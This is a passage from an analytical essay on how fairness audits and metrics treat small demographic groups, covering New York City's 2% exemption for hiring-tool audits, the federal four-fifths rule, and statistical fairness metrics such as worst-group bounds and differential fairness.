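If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. (For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median.)

*Bias Audit*, a section of the Rules of the City of New York, allows an auditor to leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must then include the auditor's justification, the number of applicants in the category and their selection rate.

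New York's exemption is mild because anyone with the selection rates can work out the missing ratio, and because the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool whatever the audit finds. The rule only removes a number from a table, whereas size weighting can turn a failing model into a passing one. But people look for the ratio, and an employer can truthfully announce that every reported ratio was above 0.8 when an unreported one was below it.

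The city illustrates the rules with an invented audit of 2,571 applicants. These are five of its 14 combinations of sex and race.

| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Pacific Islander women | 32 | 15 | 46.9% | 0.898 |
| Native American men | 24 | 11 | 45.8% | 0.878 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
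| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

Three of the 14 groups are below 2%, so an auditor could leave them out. One of them, Native American women, has the lowest ratio and the only one under 0.8. This is weaker support for the critics than it may seem, because the other two have the fourth and fifth highest ratios. And if the tool had selected one more Native American woman, their ratio would have been 0.90, moving them from last place to fourth.

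The gap between Native American women and white men is 11 points, but with so few women, a gap that large would turn up by chance more than a third of the time. The gap for Black men is 10 points and would turn up by chance less than 2% of the time. So the best evidence of unequal treatment in this table is for Black men, a large group whose ratio is just above 0.8.

### The federal guidelines

The city added the exemption after public comments on the second draft, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*. The notice describes the audit calculations as consistent with federal guidelines from 1978. Those guidelines also contain a 2% provision, so the city probably took the figure from them.

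The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), in the Code of Federal Regulations, set out the four-fifths rule. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally treat that as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the hiring procedure disadvantages the group. A smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, as the gap for Black men in the city's example might be. Even a larger difference may not count if it comes from small numbers and is not statistically significant.

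The 2% provision requires employers to check for adverse impact at least once a year for every racial, ethnic or sex group that makes up at least 2% of the local labour force or of the "applicable workforce". New York instead uses the group's share of the audit data. Suppose an employer in Alaska, where by Wang's figures 22% of people are American Indian or Alaska Native, has 5,000 applicants, of whom 90 are Alaska Native. Under a rule like New York's, the employer would not have to check this group, because it makes up 1.8% of the data. Under the federal provision the employer would have to, because the group is a large part of the local labour force.

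The difference matters most if the employer is the reason so few Alaska Native people apply. A company with a reputation for turning them away will get fewer applications from them, and a threshold based on the data could then excuse it from reporting their ratio. The federal guidelines let agencies consider whether an employer has discouraged applicants from some groups. Practitioners sometimes confuse the two versions of the threshold. For example, DCI Consulting, which carries out audits under the New York law, describes the federal provision as covering groups that are at least 2% of the labour or applicant pool.

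The guidelines also set out further steps for when numbers are small. If there have been too few selections to judge a hiring process, the employer should keep collecting data until there are enough or the job has changed substantially. If there are signs of adverse impact but the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies can consider results from a longer period, or from the same procedure used elsewhere. New York lets employers pool their data, which serves a similar purpose, but an auditor who excludes a category doesn't have to do anything further about it.

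New York City's rule has not changed since the city adopted it in 2023, but the federal guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they are unconstitutional because they allow employers to be held liable for unequal effects whatever their likely intent (Knappenberger, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Courthouse News, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, plans to withdraw its copy of the guidelines through a final rule in November 2026 that takes effect in January 2027 (*The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda*, National Law Review, 2026). The proposal has gone to the White House for review (*EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, Law360).

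Withdrawal would not change the civil rights statute, so rejected applicants could still sue over unequal effects. It would also leave New York's threshold in place. But it would remove the EEOC's version of the provision that makes employers look at the local labour force, and a separate proposal would end the duty to keep the records needed for that check.

### When 2% is enough people

A group's share of the data, as noted earlier, is the wrong test for noise. Suppose the most selected group has a selection rate of 50%, so that a group at the four-fifths line has a rate of 40%. By the sample-size formula given earlier, an auditor needs about 385 people in each group to detect that difference reliably, and 385 is 2% of 19,250 applicants. In a smaller audit, New York's 2% rule keeps some groups that are too small for this test, while in a larger one it lets the auditor drop groups that are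 big enough. With 100,000 applicants, the auditor can exclude a category of 1,999 people, about five times as many as the test requires.

Pooling employers' data can produce the same result. Suppose an Alaskan employer contributes 2,000 applicants, 400 of them Alaska Native, to a vendor's dataset, and employers in other states contribute 38,000 applicants, 200 of them Alaska Native. The combined data include 600 Alaska Native applicants, more than enough for the test. But they are 1.5% of the total, so the auditor may exclude them, even though they are 20% of the Alaskan employer's own applicants.

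A better argument for leaving out very small categories is that one of them can distort every other group's ratio. If a tool selects all three members of a tiny category, that category has the highest selection rate, 100%, and any group with a rate below 80% falls short of the four-fifths line. But an auditor can prevent this by not using tiny categories as the standard of comparison, without dropping their own ratios. The right cut-off would still be a number of people.

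### Who falls below the line

In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2024) argue that the law systematically excludes American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders, people of two or more races, people of "some other race", and intersectional groups. Their evidence is census data on New York City's population. They work for Eticas, which sells audits, and want the city to abolish the 2% rule.

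| Group | Women | Men | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.22% |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| Some other race | 0.70% | 0.67% | 1.37% |
| Two or more races | 1.83% | 1.57% | 3.40% |

The rule allows auditors to exclude these groups but doesn't require them to. People of two or more races are above 2% as a single category and fall below it only when the auditor divides them by sex. "Some other race" isn't one of the law's categories, so its absence from the audits isn't due to its size. That leaves American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, who would fall below the threshold in any audit whose applicants resembled the city's population.

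Audits often do have too little data on these groups. If applicants matched the population, an audit would need about 175,000 applicants to include 385 American Indians and Alaska Natives, and nearly a million to include 385 Pacific Islanders. Abolishing the 2% rule would put these groups' ratios back in the table, but in most audits the ratios would be mostly noise.

Published audits show that auditors use the exemption. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year looking for every audit that employers and vendors had published under the law. By early November 2024 they had found 116, in 44 reports. They found that the 2% rule frequently led auditors to omit impact ratios for Pacific Islanders and for American Indians and Alaska Natives. They also cite an earlier study by Wright and colleagues, in which 20% of the 386 impact ratios in 13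 audit reports had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups.

Official statistics suggest that at least one of the omitted groups is badly off. This table combines the Census Bureau's poverty rates for 2022 with the National Center for Health Statistics' provisional estimates of life expectancy for 2021.

| Group | Poverty rate | Life expectancy (years) |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 25.0% | 65.2 |
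| Black | 17.1% | 70.8 |
| Hispanic | 16.9% | 77.7 |
| White, not Hispanic | 8.6% | 76.4 |
| Asian | 8.6% | 83.5 |
| Everyone | 11.5% | 76.1 |

American Indians and Alaska Natives have the highest poverty rate and the lowest life expectancy by a wide margin. The gap in life expectancy is larger than in a normal year because the pandemic had hit them especially hard by 2021. Their poverty rate is less certain than the other figures because the survey includes few of them. Neither release has a separate figure for Pacific Islanders, so these tables leave them out, as many of the audits do.

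None of this shows that hiring tools treat American Indians worse than other applicants. The poverty figures measure how people's lives are going, which is what prioritarians care about, whereas the audits measure selection rates. The ratios that auditors did report show a mixed pattern. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits, and all of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined. In 41% of the sets of results that included a low ratio, a non-white group had a selection rate less than four-fifths of a white group's. In the other 59%, the group with the lower rate and the group it was compared with both varied, with few clear trends.

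### Applicants with no recorded race or sex

Many applicants don't appear in any category. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits were missing the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits those applicants far outnumbered the rest. The law requires auditors to report the number of applicants with missing information, but these applicants' results don't count towards any group's selection rate.

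To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues worked out the most extreme possibilities. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and another x applicants have no recorded race or sex. If all x belonged to the group, then

s / (n + x) ≤ the group's selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all of them, and the upper limit assumes that it selected all of them. In the city's invented audit, x is 250. The selection rate could be anywhere from 31% to 70% for white women, who have 385 known applicants, and from 3% to 96% for Native American women, who have 17.

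The applicants with missing information probably don't all belong to one tiny group. If the 250 were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, only about two would be Native American women, and the range would shrink to between 37% and 47%. Gerchick and colleagues tried both assumptions on the real audits. In the extreme case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28% when missing applicants were distributed like the known ones.

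The second assumption may be too optimistic for disadvantaged groups, whose members may have more reason not to disclose their race. A larger audit doesn't help, because the number of people who leave their race blank grows with it.

The city also lets auditors use test data, which may be artificial, when there isn't enough real data for what it calls a "statistically significant bias audit". About 16% of the reports used test data. Gerchick and colleagues found that some audits drew applicants' scores from a random number generator, and that others used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate. An auditor can include any number of Pacific Islanders in artificial data, but random scores don't show how the tool treats real Pacific Islanders.

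New York City takes its sex, race and ethnicity categories from the EEO-1, a form on which American companies with at least 100 employees report their workers' demographics each year. In July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted 2–1 to propose abolishing the form, as Greene (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. The commissioners argued that the data are unnecessary for enforcing the law and may even promote discrimination. Seyfarth, a law firm, advises employers that the form remains until the agency issues a final rule. If the form is abolished, the city's definition will refer to categories that no employer has to report, and the city may have to write its own.

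That would not necessarily be bad for small groups. The 1978 guidelines counted Pacific Islanders as Asians, while the city's current categories treat them separately. A city that chose its own categories could divide the Asian category further. A Pew Research Center analysis of 2019 data found that 25% of Burmese Americans were poor, compared with 6% of Indian Americans. A New York audit counts both groups as "Asian", so an auditor could report a good ratio for Asian applicants without learning anything about Burmese applicants.

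### What happened in face analysis

The best-known evidence that AI systems work worst for people who are rare in the data comes from face analysis. The error rates that Kong quotes, 21% to 35% for darker-skinned women, come from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They suspected that tests using existing photograph collections missed errors, since about 80% of the people in one collection and 86% in another had lighter skin. So they built a more balanced collection, with photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries.

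Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the same three companies and found that their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 2%, 4% and 17%. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 22.5%. The original three companies most likely reduced their error rates because the first study had made them public, which is a good argument for evaluating neglected groups.

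Still, darker-skinned women are a very large group worldwide. They were underrepresented in the photographs, and evaluators had rarely looked at skin type and gender together. *Gender Shades* is therefore better evidence against unbalanced data and coarse categories than against size thresholds.

In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms, which decide whether two photographs show the same person. On American police photographs, false matches, which can make an innocent person a suspect, were most common for American Indians. NIST could measure this because its database was large enough to include enough American Indians despite their small share. An evaluator who had excluded them for being below 2% of the population would have missed the group with the highest false match rate in that part of the study.

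The same tests show that a group's rarity in the population doesn't cause the errors. Many algorithms produced more false matches for East Asian faces than for European ones, but some algorithms from Chinese developers did not, probably because those developers trained them on more East Asian faces.

### Size as a stand-in for disadvantage

If small size were a good sign of disadvantage, evaluators could protect the worst off simply by protecting small groups. Within the racial categories of New York's law, it looks like quite a good sign. The categories that fall below 2% of the city's population are the Indigenous ones, and American Indians and Alaska Natives are the poorest group in the national figures. This is partly because their small numbers are themselves a result of conquest and forced removal. (Pacific Islanders are rare in New York mostly because the Pacific is far away.)

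Whether the groups left out are the worst off depends on the place and on how people are categorized. A 2% rule would leave out Asian patients at two of the American hospitals mentioned earlier, where they are about 1% of the total, although Asian Americans have a below-average poverty rate and the longest life expectancy in the table. If evaluators divided applicants by income instead of race, the rule would leave out the richest 1% and include the poorest fifth.

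Many of the worst off also belong to large groups. Black and Hispanic people make up about 20% and 28% of New York's population in the census data. If we count both groups as disadvantaged, along with American Indians, Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders, then only about one in 190 people in disadvantaged racial groups belongs to a group small enough to exempt. Exempting the small groups would therefore leave out very few disadvantaged people, even if most members of those groups are disadvantaged. An evaluator who wanted to help as many badly off applicants as possible would start with the gap for Black men.

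Other disadvantaged people are missing for reasons unrelated to group size, so changing the size threshold wouldn't bring them into the audit. The law doesn't cover disability, although more than one in eight Americans has one. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 37% of disabled Americans aged 16 to 64 had a job in 2023, compared with 75% of other people that age. Gerchick and colleagues cite research on how industry lobbying shaped the law's failure to cover disability, age and pregnancy. The audit also leaves out nonbinary applicants, much as the airport scanner's two buttons did.

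The factual premise is therefore true of New York's rule in a limited sense. The exemption applies to some of the worst-off people in the country, which is enough to raise the objection. But the evidence comes from one list of racial categories in one country, so it gives no reason to expect small groups in general to be worse off than large ones, particularly when an evaluator creates hundreds of small groups by combining attributes.

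For many groups, disadvantage is easier to measure than a model's performance, so evaluators don't need to use size as a stand-in for it. An auditor with 17 Native American women in the data can't tell how the hiring tool treats them, but can look up their poverty rate in national surveys that include far more of them. The auditor could then argue for collecting more data on them rather than on an equally small group that is doing well. For people whom official surveys also miss, such as undocumented migrants, the auditor would have to rely on other evidence, including what they say about their own lives.

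## Metrics that set one minimum standard for every group

Himmelreich and colleagues propose two metrics to replace size weighting. Both drop the comparison with the average and test whether a model reaches a fixed minimum accuracy, such as 80%, for every group, which makes them sufficientarian. Both metrics depend on the number of members in a group, because it determines how much evidence the evaluator has, but not on the group's share of the data.

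### The optimist and the pessimist

For each group of n people, the evaluator calculates a range:

m(G) ± 1.64 × √(m(G)(1 − m(G)) / n)

The figure 1.64 allows a 5% chance of error at each end. The optimist's metric is the lowest upper end among all the groups, and the pessimist's metric is the lowest lower end. An evaluator who uses the optimist's metric presumes that the model is good enough until the data show otherwise, as a criminal court presumes innocence. The pessimist's metric reverses the burden of proof. If a model's measured accuracy is 50%, the two ends are:

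| People in the group | Lower end (pessimist) | Upper end (optimist) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 53% |

If a hospital requires 70% accuracy, the group of 1,000 makes the model fail under the optimist's metric, but the group of ten does not. Under the pessimist's metric, either group makes it fail.

Both metrics satisfy minimal justice, since the required figure is the same for every group. They also avoid the worst feature of size weighting, because a model with a bad result for a million people would fail even if those people made up only 1% of the data.

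But the same standard is harder to enforce for a small group. Suppose a model's true accuracy for a group is 60%, ten points below what the hospital requires. If the group has 1,000 members, the optimist's metric will almost certainly reveal the shortfall. If it has ten, the model fails only if it gets four or fewer right, which happens about 17% of the time. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that for a small group, the certified figure may be far above the true one.

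They mostly don't address multiple testing. The optimist's metric needs a correction for it, which raises the upper ends and so further reduces the influence of small groups. The pessimist's metric doesn't need one, because the evaluator would approve a bad model by mistake only after getting a misleadingly good result for the very group it serves badly, and the 5% limit already covers that.

### Which groups decide the score

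Himmelreich and colleagues calculated both metrics on 18 public datasets, using models built from decision trees and groups formed by combining attributes such as race, sex and age. They started with 20 datasets but dropped two on which the models were 100% accurate. Four of the results are below.

| Dataset | Group that sets the optimist's score | Score | Group that sets the pessimist's score | Score |
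|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 4,256 white men in their fifties | 81% | 10 men in their sixties of "other" race | 69% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 1,563 African-American men aged 25–45 | 99% | 6 Native American men aged 25–45 | 79% |
| Credit default | 2,771 men in their forties | 82% | 12 women in their seventies | 70% |
| NLSY (youth survey) | 179 adult women listed as German | 88% | 1 girl listed as Hawaiian | −11% |

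As far as anyone can tell, the model does not serve the ten men in the Adult data badly. Their score implies a measured accuracy of about 87%, compared with 80% for the white men in their fifties. They set the pessimist's score only because their group is so small. They have almost no influence on the optimist's score, because even if the model got four of the ten wrong, their upper end would be 85%, still above the white men's.

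The pattern is similar elsewhere. The two metrics pick different groups in 11 of the 18 datasets, and in 10 of those the pessimist's group is the smaller one. Six of the pessimist's scores depend on 12 people or fewer.

This makes the pessimist's metric hard to use when there are many groups. Suppose a model is 90% accurate for every group and the hospital requires 70%. A group of ten will block approval if the model gets two or more of its members wrong, which happens about 26% of the time. With twenty such groups, at least one will almost always block it. The hospital could collect more data. But it could also stop recording race or merge the ten men into a larger category, which would probably raise the score without any change to the model. Himmelreich and colleagues themselves say that a fairness metric should not improve just because someone drops data on group identity.

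A newer metric in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* has the opposite problem. It measures gaps between groups instead of a minimum standard, and it counts only the part of a gap that noise can't explain. If a group is 15 points behind and the margin of error is 4 points, the metric counts 11 points, but if the margin is 16 points, it counts zero. The score is the average across all groups. Problems in small groups can therefore go undetected, as they do under the optimist's metric, and including small groups can also hide other groups' gaps by lowering the average. If one of ten groups counts for 11 points and the rest for zero, the average is 1.1, but adding 90 tiny groups with no detectable gap cuts it to 0.11.

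An evaluator can avoid choosing between the optimist and the pessimist by reporting both figures. For the Adult data, the evaluator would report that the lowest accuracy for any group is between 69% and 81%. A standard of 65% is then met and a standard of 85% is not, but it is not yet known whether a standard of 75% is met.

### Does the optimist's metric discourage data collection?

Himmelreich and colleagues found no sign in practice that the optimist's metric creates a perverse incentive to collect less data. It might seem to, because a developer with little data on a group is unlikely to fail the standard because of that group. To test this, they simulated data collection. For each dataset they took the group that decided the score, trained models with 10% of its members, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and recalculated the metrics each time. In a second version they varied the size of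 the whole dataset. The optimist's score tended to rise as the data grew.

The result is weaker than it looks because the researchers trained each model on two thirds of the data but measured its accuracy on all of it. The model had therefore already seen the answers of most people in the test. The software didn't let the researchers separate the training data from the test data. They say this is good enough for comparing metrics, but it makes the accuracy figures too high, and the rise might look different on new people.

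The experiment also retrained the model at every step, and if more data makes a model better, its score can rise even though the ranges narrow. But an auditor often collects data on a finished model. The model's true accuracy then stays the same while the upper end of the range falls towards it, so the optimist's score tends to fall. For a group with 80% measured accuracy, the upper end is about 87% with 100 people and 82% with 1,000. Anyone who evaluates a model without being able to improve it therefore has an incentive to avoid collecting more data. The pessimist's score tends to rise instead, because more data on the deciding group usually raises the lower end of its range.

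### When every prediction is right

The formula for the range has a flaw that matters most for the smallest groups. If a model gets every prediction right, m(G) is 1 and the expression under the square root is zero, so the range has no width. A model that makes one correct prediction for a group of one therefore scores 100% even under the pessimist's metric, while a model that gets 900 out of 1,000 right scores only 88%. If the single prediction is wrong, both ends of the range are 0%, so an error on one person makes the model fail even under the optimist's metric.

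The flaw affects the published results. In a dataset on firefighters' promotions, the optimist's score comes from a group of 27 Black candidates, for whom the models made no mistakes. That group's upper end is exactly 100%, while the upper end for white candidates, for whom the models made a few mistakes, is an impossible 101%. The metric therefore ranks a group with perfect results as the worst. One mistake among the 27 would have raised their upper end to 102%. The −11% in the youth survey comes from the same formula.

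*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper on testing language models with small question sets, criticizes this kind of interval because it shrinks to zero width when every answer is right and can extend below 0% or above 100%. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* similarly criticizes a fairness test based on each group's accuracy for relying only on large-sample formulas.

One repair is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. The usual formula calculates the noise as if the measured accuracy were the true one. Wilson's method instead tries every possible true accuracy p, calculates how much noise there would be if p were true, and keeps the values that are compatible with the measurement:

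|m(G) − p| ≤ 1.64 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If all n predictions are right, the lowest value that satisfies this is n / (n + 1.64²), or about n / (n + 2.7). That value is 27% for one correct prediction, 79% for ten, and 97% for 100. If there is only one prediction and it is wrong, the highest value is 73% instead of zero.

The repair makes the optimist's metric sensible but the pessimist's even harder to satisfy. Even with perfect results, a group needs at least 11 members to certify 80% accuracy and at least 52 to certify 95%. Lum and colleagues note that many of the groups defined by race and ten-year age band in the Adult data contain one person. With Wilson's formula, any such group would keep the pessimist's score at or below 27%, however good the model was. The faulty formula hid this problem by treating perfect results in tiny groups as proof of perfect accuracy.

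### Ratios between the best- and worst-served groups

Other researchers stop weighting groups by size but still aim for equality. In *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021) worry that developers drop Indigenous and transgender people from their data as statistically insignificant, or merge them with other minorities. They propose dividing the lowest group's result by the highest group's, so a ratio of 1 means all groups have equal results. In their example, the true positive rates run from 50% to 94.4%, which gives a ratio of 0.50 / 0.944 = 0.53.

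This ratio counts every group fully, even when its measured accuracy is noisy. In the earlier example of 100 groups of 50 people and a model that is 80% accurate for all of them, the best and worst groups will typically measure about 94% and 66%. The ratio is then about 0.7, which is below four-fifths even though the model is equally accurate for every group. Ghosh and colleagues list very small groups as a limitation and suggest adding significance tests. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* also objects that such comparisons require evaluating every subgroup and suffer from sparse data.

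Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, give the best-developed version, which they call differential fairness. A model satisfies it at level ε if, for every outcome and every pair of groups,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(outcome | group 1) / P(outcome | group 2) ≤ e^ε

Perfect equality is ε = 0, and the four-fifths rule corresponds to ε = 0.22. The condition covers bad outcomes as well as good ones, which can make it strict. If a lender approves 95% of one group and 90% of another, the approval rates are close, but the second group's refusal rate is twice the first's, so ε is 0.69.

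"An Intersectional Definition of Fairness" proposes differential fairness, partly in response to size weighting. Its measure, ε, is the largest log ratio between any two groups' rates of the same outcome. If a model gives favourable decisions to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority, ε is 2.08 whatever the minority's size, whereas the size-weighted disparity approaches zero as the minority shrinks. The paper also proves that any limit on ε that holds for the smallest intersections holds for the larger groups they make up, because a larger group's rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates and so can't be more extreme than all of them. In the paper's example of university admissions, ε is 1.51 for combinations of race and gender, 0.87 for race alone and 0.23 for gender alone.

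Foulds and colleagues trained neural networks with a penalty on ε. On the Adult data, ε fell from 1.65 to 0.43 while accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.1%. Those values of ε come from the probabilities the networks assign, but for the yes/no decisions people would receive, ε fell only from 2.12 to 1.60. At 1.60, one group could still be about five times as likely as another to get some outcome. On the COMPAS data, the penalty improved fairness for groups of every size, while a penalty on size-weighted disparity did not improve it for small groups.

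To apply one minimum standard to every group, the evaluator needs a reasonable amount of data on each one, whereas the guarantee for size weighting depends only on the total. Foulds and colleagues accept this requirement because they expect most applications to involve 4 to 32 groups. They also add a small constant to the counts, since a group of three with no approvals would otherwise make ε infinite.

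### Levelling down

A developer can improve any of these ratios by making the model worse for the group it serves best. Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Without Leveling Down*, compare two models:

| | Worst-served group | Best-served group | Ratio | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 60% | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| Model B | 65% | 95% | 0.68 | 0.38 |

The figures are true positive rates, and ε here applies only to that measure. Model B is better for both groups, but A is fairer by both metrics and would pass a four-fifths test that B fails. Moving from B to A is levelling down, and a prioritarian sees nothing good in it because nobody gains. A minimum standard doesn't reward levelling down, because lowering the best group's results can't help the worst group reach 60%.

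Maheshwari and colleagues found an example in practice. They trained models to detect smiles in about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with groups defined by sex, age, attractiveness and pale skin. An ordinary model had false positive rates from 8% for the best-served group to 36% for the worst. FairGrad, a method designed to make models fairer, produced rates from 14% to 39%. Both ends got worse, yet ε improved slightly, from 0.36 to 0.34. (That difference is within the variation between training runs, so the safer conclusion is that the metric failed to register the harm.)

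Their claim that most fairness methods level down depends on a broad definition, which counts any method that makes either the best or the worst group worse off than under the ordinary model. One method raised the best group's false positive rate from 8% to 9% and lowered the worst group's from 36% to 34%. They count this as levelling down, but a prioritarian might well approve because the worst group gained. Of the four methods they tried on the photographs, only FairGrad made both the best and the worst group worse off and received a better score for it.

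The methods nearly stopped helping as the number of groups grew, which is a more worrying result for small groups. With one attribute, the best method improved the worst group's result by 26 points over the ordinary model, but with four attributes only one method improved it at all, by 3 points. Maheshwari and colleagues attribute the decline in the worst group's results to having fewer training examples per group.

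They propose a new measure that combines the worst group's error rate with a comparison between groups:

α × (worst error) + (1 − α) × (best error / worst error)

A lower score is supposed to be fairer, and α sets the balance between the two terms. But the second term is highest, at 1, when the groups have identical error rates, and it falls as the best group pulls ahead. With α at 0.5, error rates of 8% and 36% score 0.29, while 36% for every group scores 0.68. The measure therefore penalizes equality as well as levelling down. Reporting the worst group's result next to the gap would be simpler. Maheshwari and colleagues also assume that each group has enough people to measure its performance.

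### Welfare functions and groups with little data

One could also train a model to do as well as possible for the worst-served group, or for some average that leans towards it. Cousins (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem*, studies a family of such averages:

(w₁L₁^p + w₂L₂^p + …)^(1/p)

L is each group's average loss, such as its error rate, w is the group's weight, and p is at least 1. At p = 1 the score is the ordinary weighted average, and as p grows it approaches the worst group's loss. Suppose the error rate is 20% for a group of 9,900 people and 50% for a group of 100, and each group is weighted by its share of the population. The score is 20.3% at p = 1, 20.5% at p = 2 and 32% at p = 10, and it approaches 50% as p keeps growing. Intermediate values of p give a score that resembles the prioritarian sum from earlier, but it counts groups' losses instead of individuals'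 well-being. Cousins favors having these intermediate options because a rule that looks only at the worst group can let a tiny minority or an outlier determine the result.

Training on these scores tends to overfit to groups with little data, so a model can look fair in training and be systematically worse for those groups in use. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, each 70% accurate for some group, and tests them on ten of its members. If the models' mistakes are independent, about three of them will get all ten right by luck. A developer who picks one of those three will think the model has no problem with that group.

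Cousins proposes training on the upper end of each group's estimated loss, which applies the pessimist's reasoning to training. By the Wilson formula, ten correct predictions out of ten are consistent with an error rate as high as 21%, so the developer would use 21% as the group's error rate instead of zero. A poorly measured group then continues to influence the model until there is evidence that the model serves it well. The paper's argument is theoretical, with no experiments showing how much small groups would gain.

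The theory also gives an estimate of how much one more person's data would improve the worst-case score:

gain ≈ (margin of error × weight) / (2 × people sampled) × (group's loss / overall score)^(p − 1)

Suppose one group has 5,000 people in the data, another has 100, and the groups are weighted by size. Because margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample size, adding one person from the small group is worth about seven times as much as adding one from the large group. This is true even at p = 1, when a worse-served group gets no priority. At p = 2, the ratio rises to about 27 if the error rates are 18% for the large group and 70% for the small one. So a planner who gives no group priority may still have reason to look for more members of a small group, provided they don't cost too much more to find.

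### The weak and strong claims

Under the weak version of the objection, it is wrong to set a lower standard for the worst off, while under the strong version, they are owed extra effort.

| Metric | Can a badly served small group make the model fail? | Can levelling down improve the score? | Does it encourage more data on small groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist's | Rarely | No | No, unless the data also improve the model |
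| Pessimist's | Yes, and so can a well-served one | No | Yes, but also dropping or merging groups |
| Worst-case ratio | Yes, and so can noise | Yes | Sometimes, to reduce noise |
| Differential fairness | Yes, and so can noise | Yes | Sometimes, to reduce noise |
| Power mean with cautious estimates | Depends on the weights and p | No | Yes |

All of these metrics except the power mean apply one formal standard to every group, which is all the weak claim literally requires. The optimist's metric does this too but rarely protects small groups, so if the weak claim is meant to protect anyone, it must cover the burden of proof as well as the pass mark.

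The pessimist's metric is closer to the strong claim, because the hospital can't approve the model until it knows how well the model performs for refugees. That makes sense for a new model that could do serious harm, but less sense if the current alternative is worse, since refugees would also lose any benefits the model might have brought them. Once every group has reached the minimum, neither the optimist's nor the pessimist's metric gives a reason to do more. If the standard is 80%, a model that is known to be 81% accurate for refugees and 99% accurate for everyone else passes, even if the developer could close the gap without giving anything up. A prioritarian would object to that, as would Lazar and Stone.

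A fixed minimum can also be unreachable. In the earlier example of a disease that is inherently hard to predict in one group, nobody could exceed 60% accuracy for that group, so a 70% minimum would keep the model out of use permanently.

None of these metrics uses information about how well off people are, so ten Swiss bankers can block approval just as ten refugees can. Only the power mean has an obvious way to account for disadvantage, through its weights. An evaluator could give refugees more weight than their numbers alone would justify, but would have to say how much more and defend that figure to everyone else.

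## Measuring performance for groups with few people

To learn more about how a model serves a group of ten people, an evaluator can analyze the data on those ten more thoroughly, use data on other people, or look for non-statistical evidence. Changing the fairness metric doesn't add information about the group. The methods that reduce noise the most assume that the group resembles other groups, which may be false for the people the prioritarian objection is about.

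### How large a disparity has to be

In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, a paper reprinted in the thesis, Ferrara and four colleagues calculate how badly a model must treat a small group before an evaluator can detect it from the data. The calculation concerns the model's decisions rather than its accuracy, and the evaluator wants to know whether the model rejects members of the group more often than applicants overall.

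Suppose the model rejects 30% of applicants overall, and the group has ten applicants. Before looking at the group's results, the method treats every rejection rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If the model rejects k of the ten, and there is enough data on everyone else to take the 30% as exact, the probability that the group's true rejection rate is no higher than 30% equals

P(at least k + 1 successes in 11 tries, with a 30% chance of success in each)

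This is 7.8% for five rejections and 2.2% for six. A test at the 5% level allows 2.5% in each direction, so it takes six rejections to show a disparity, which matches the published figure. The limits are higher when the model rejects more people.

| Overall rejection rate | Rejections needed in a group of ten | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 30 points |
| 40% | 8 | 40 points |
| 50% | 9 | 40 points |
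| 90% | Not even 10 is enough | – |

These are measured gaps, and a true gap of the same size can still go undetected. If the model's true rejection rate for the group is 60%, it will reject at least six of the ten people only 63% of the time.

When a model rejects 90% of people overall, the test cannot detect a disadvantage to a group of fewer than 35, even if every member is rejected. By the same calculation, three acceptances in a group of ten would be enough to show that the model favours the group. So when a benefit is scarce, as a good job usually is, an audit can detect favouritism towards a group of ten but not discrimination against it.

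### Size-adaptive testing

The paper's own proposal is to replace the fixed tolerance with a significance test that suits the amount of data. The evaluator counts the accepted and rejected applicants inside the group, and the accepted and rejected applicants outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, the evaluator uses a Wald test, which divides the gap in acceptance rates by its standard error:

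z = [r(G) − r(rest)] / √[ r(G)(1 − r(G)) / n(G) + r(rest)(1 − r(rest)) / n(rest) ]

Here r is an acceptance rate and n is a number of people. A value of z above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a violation.

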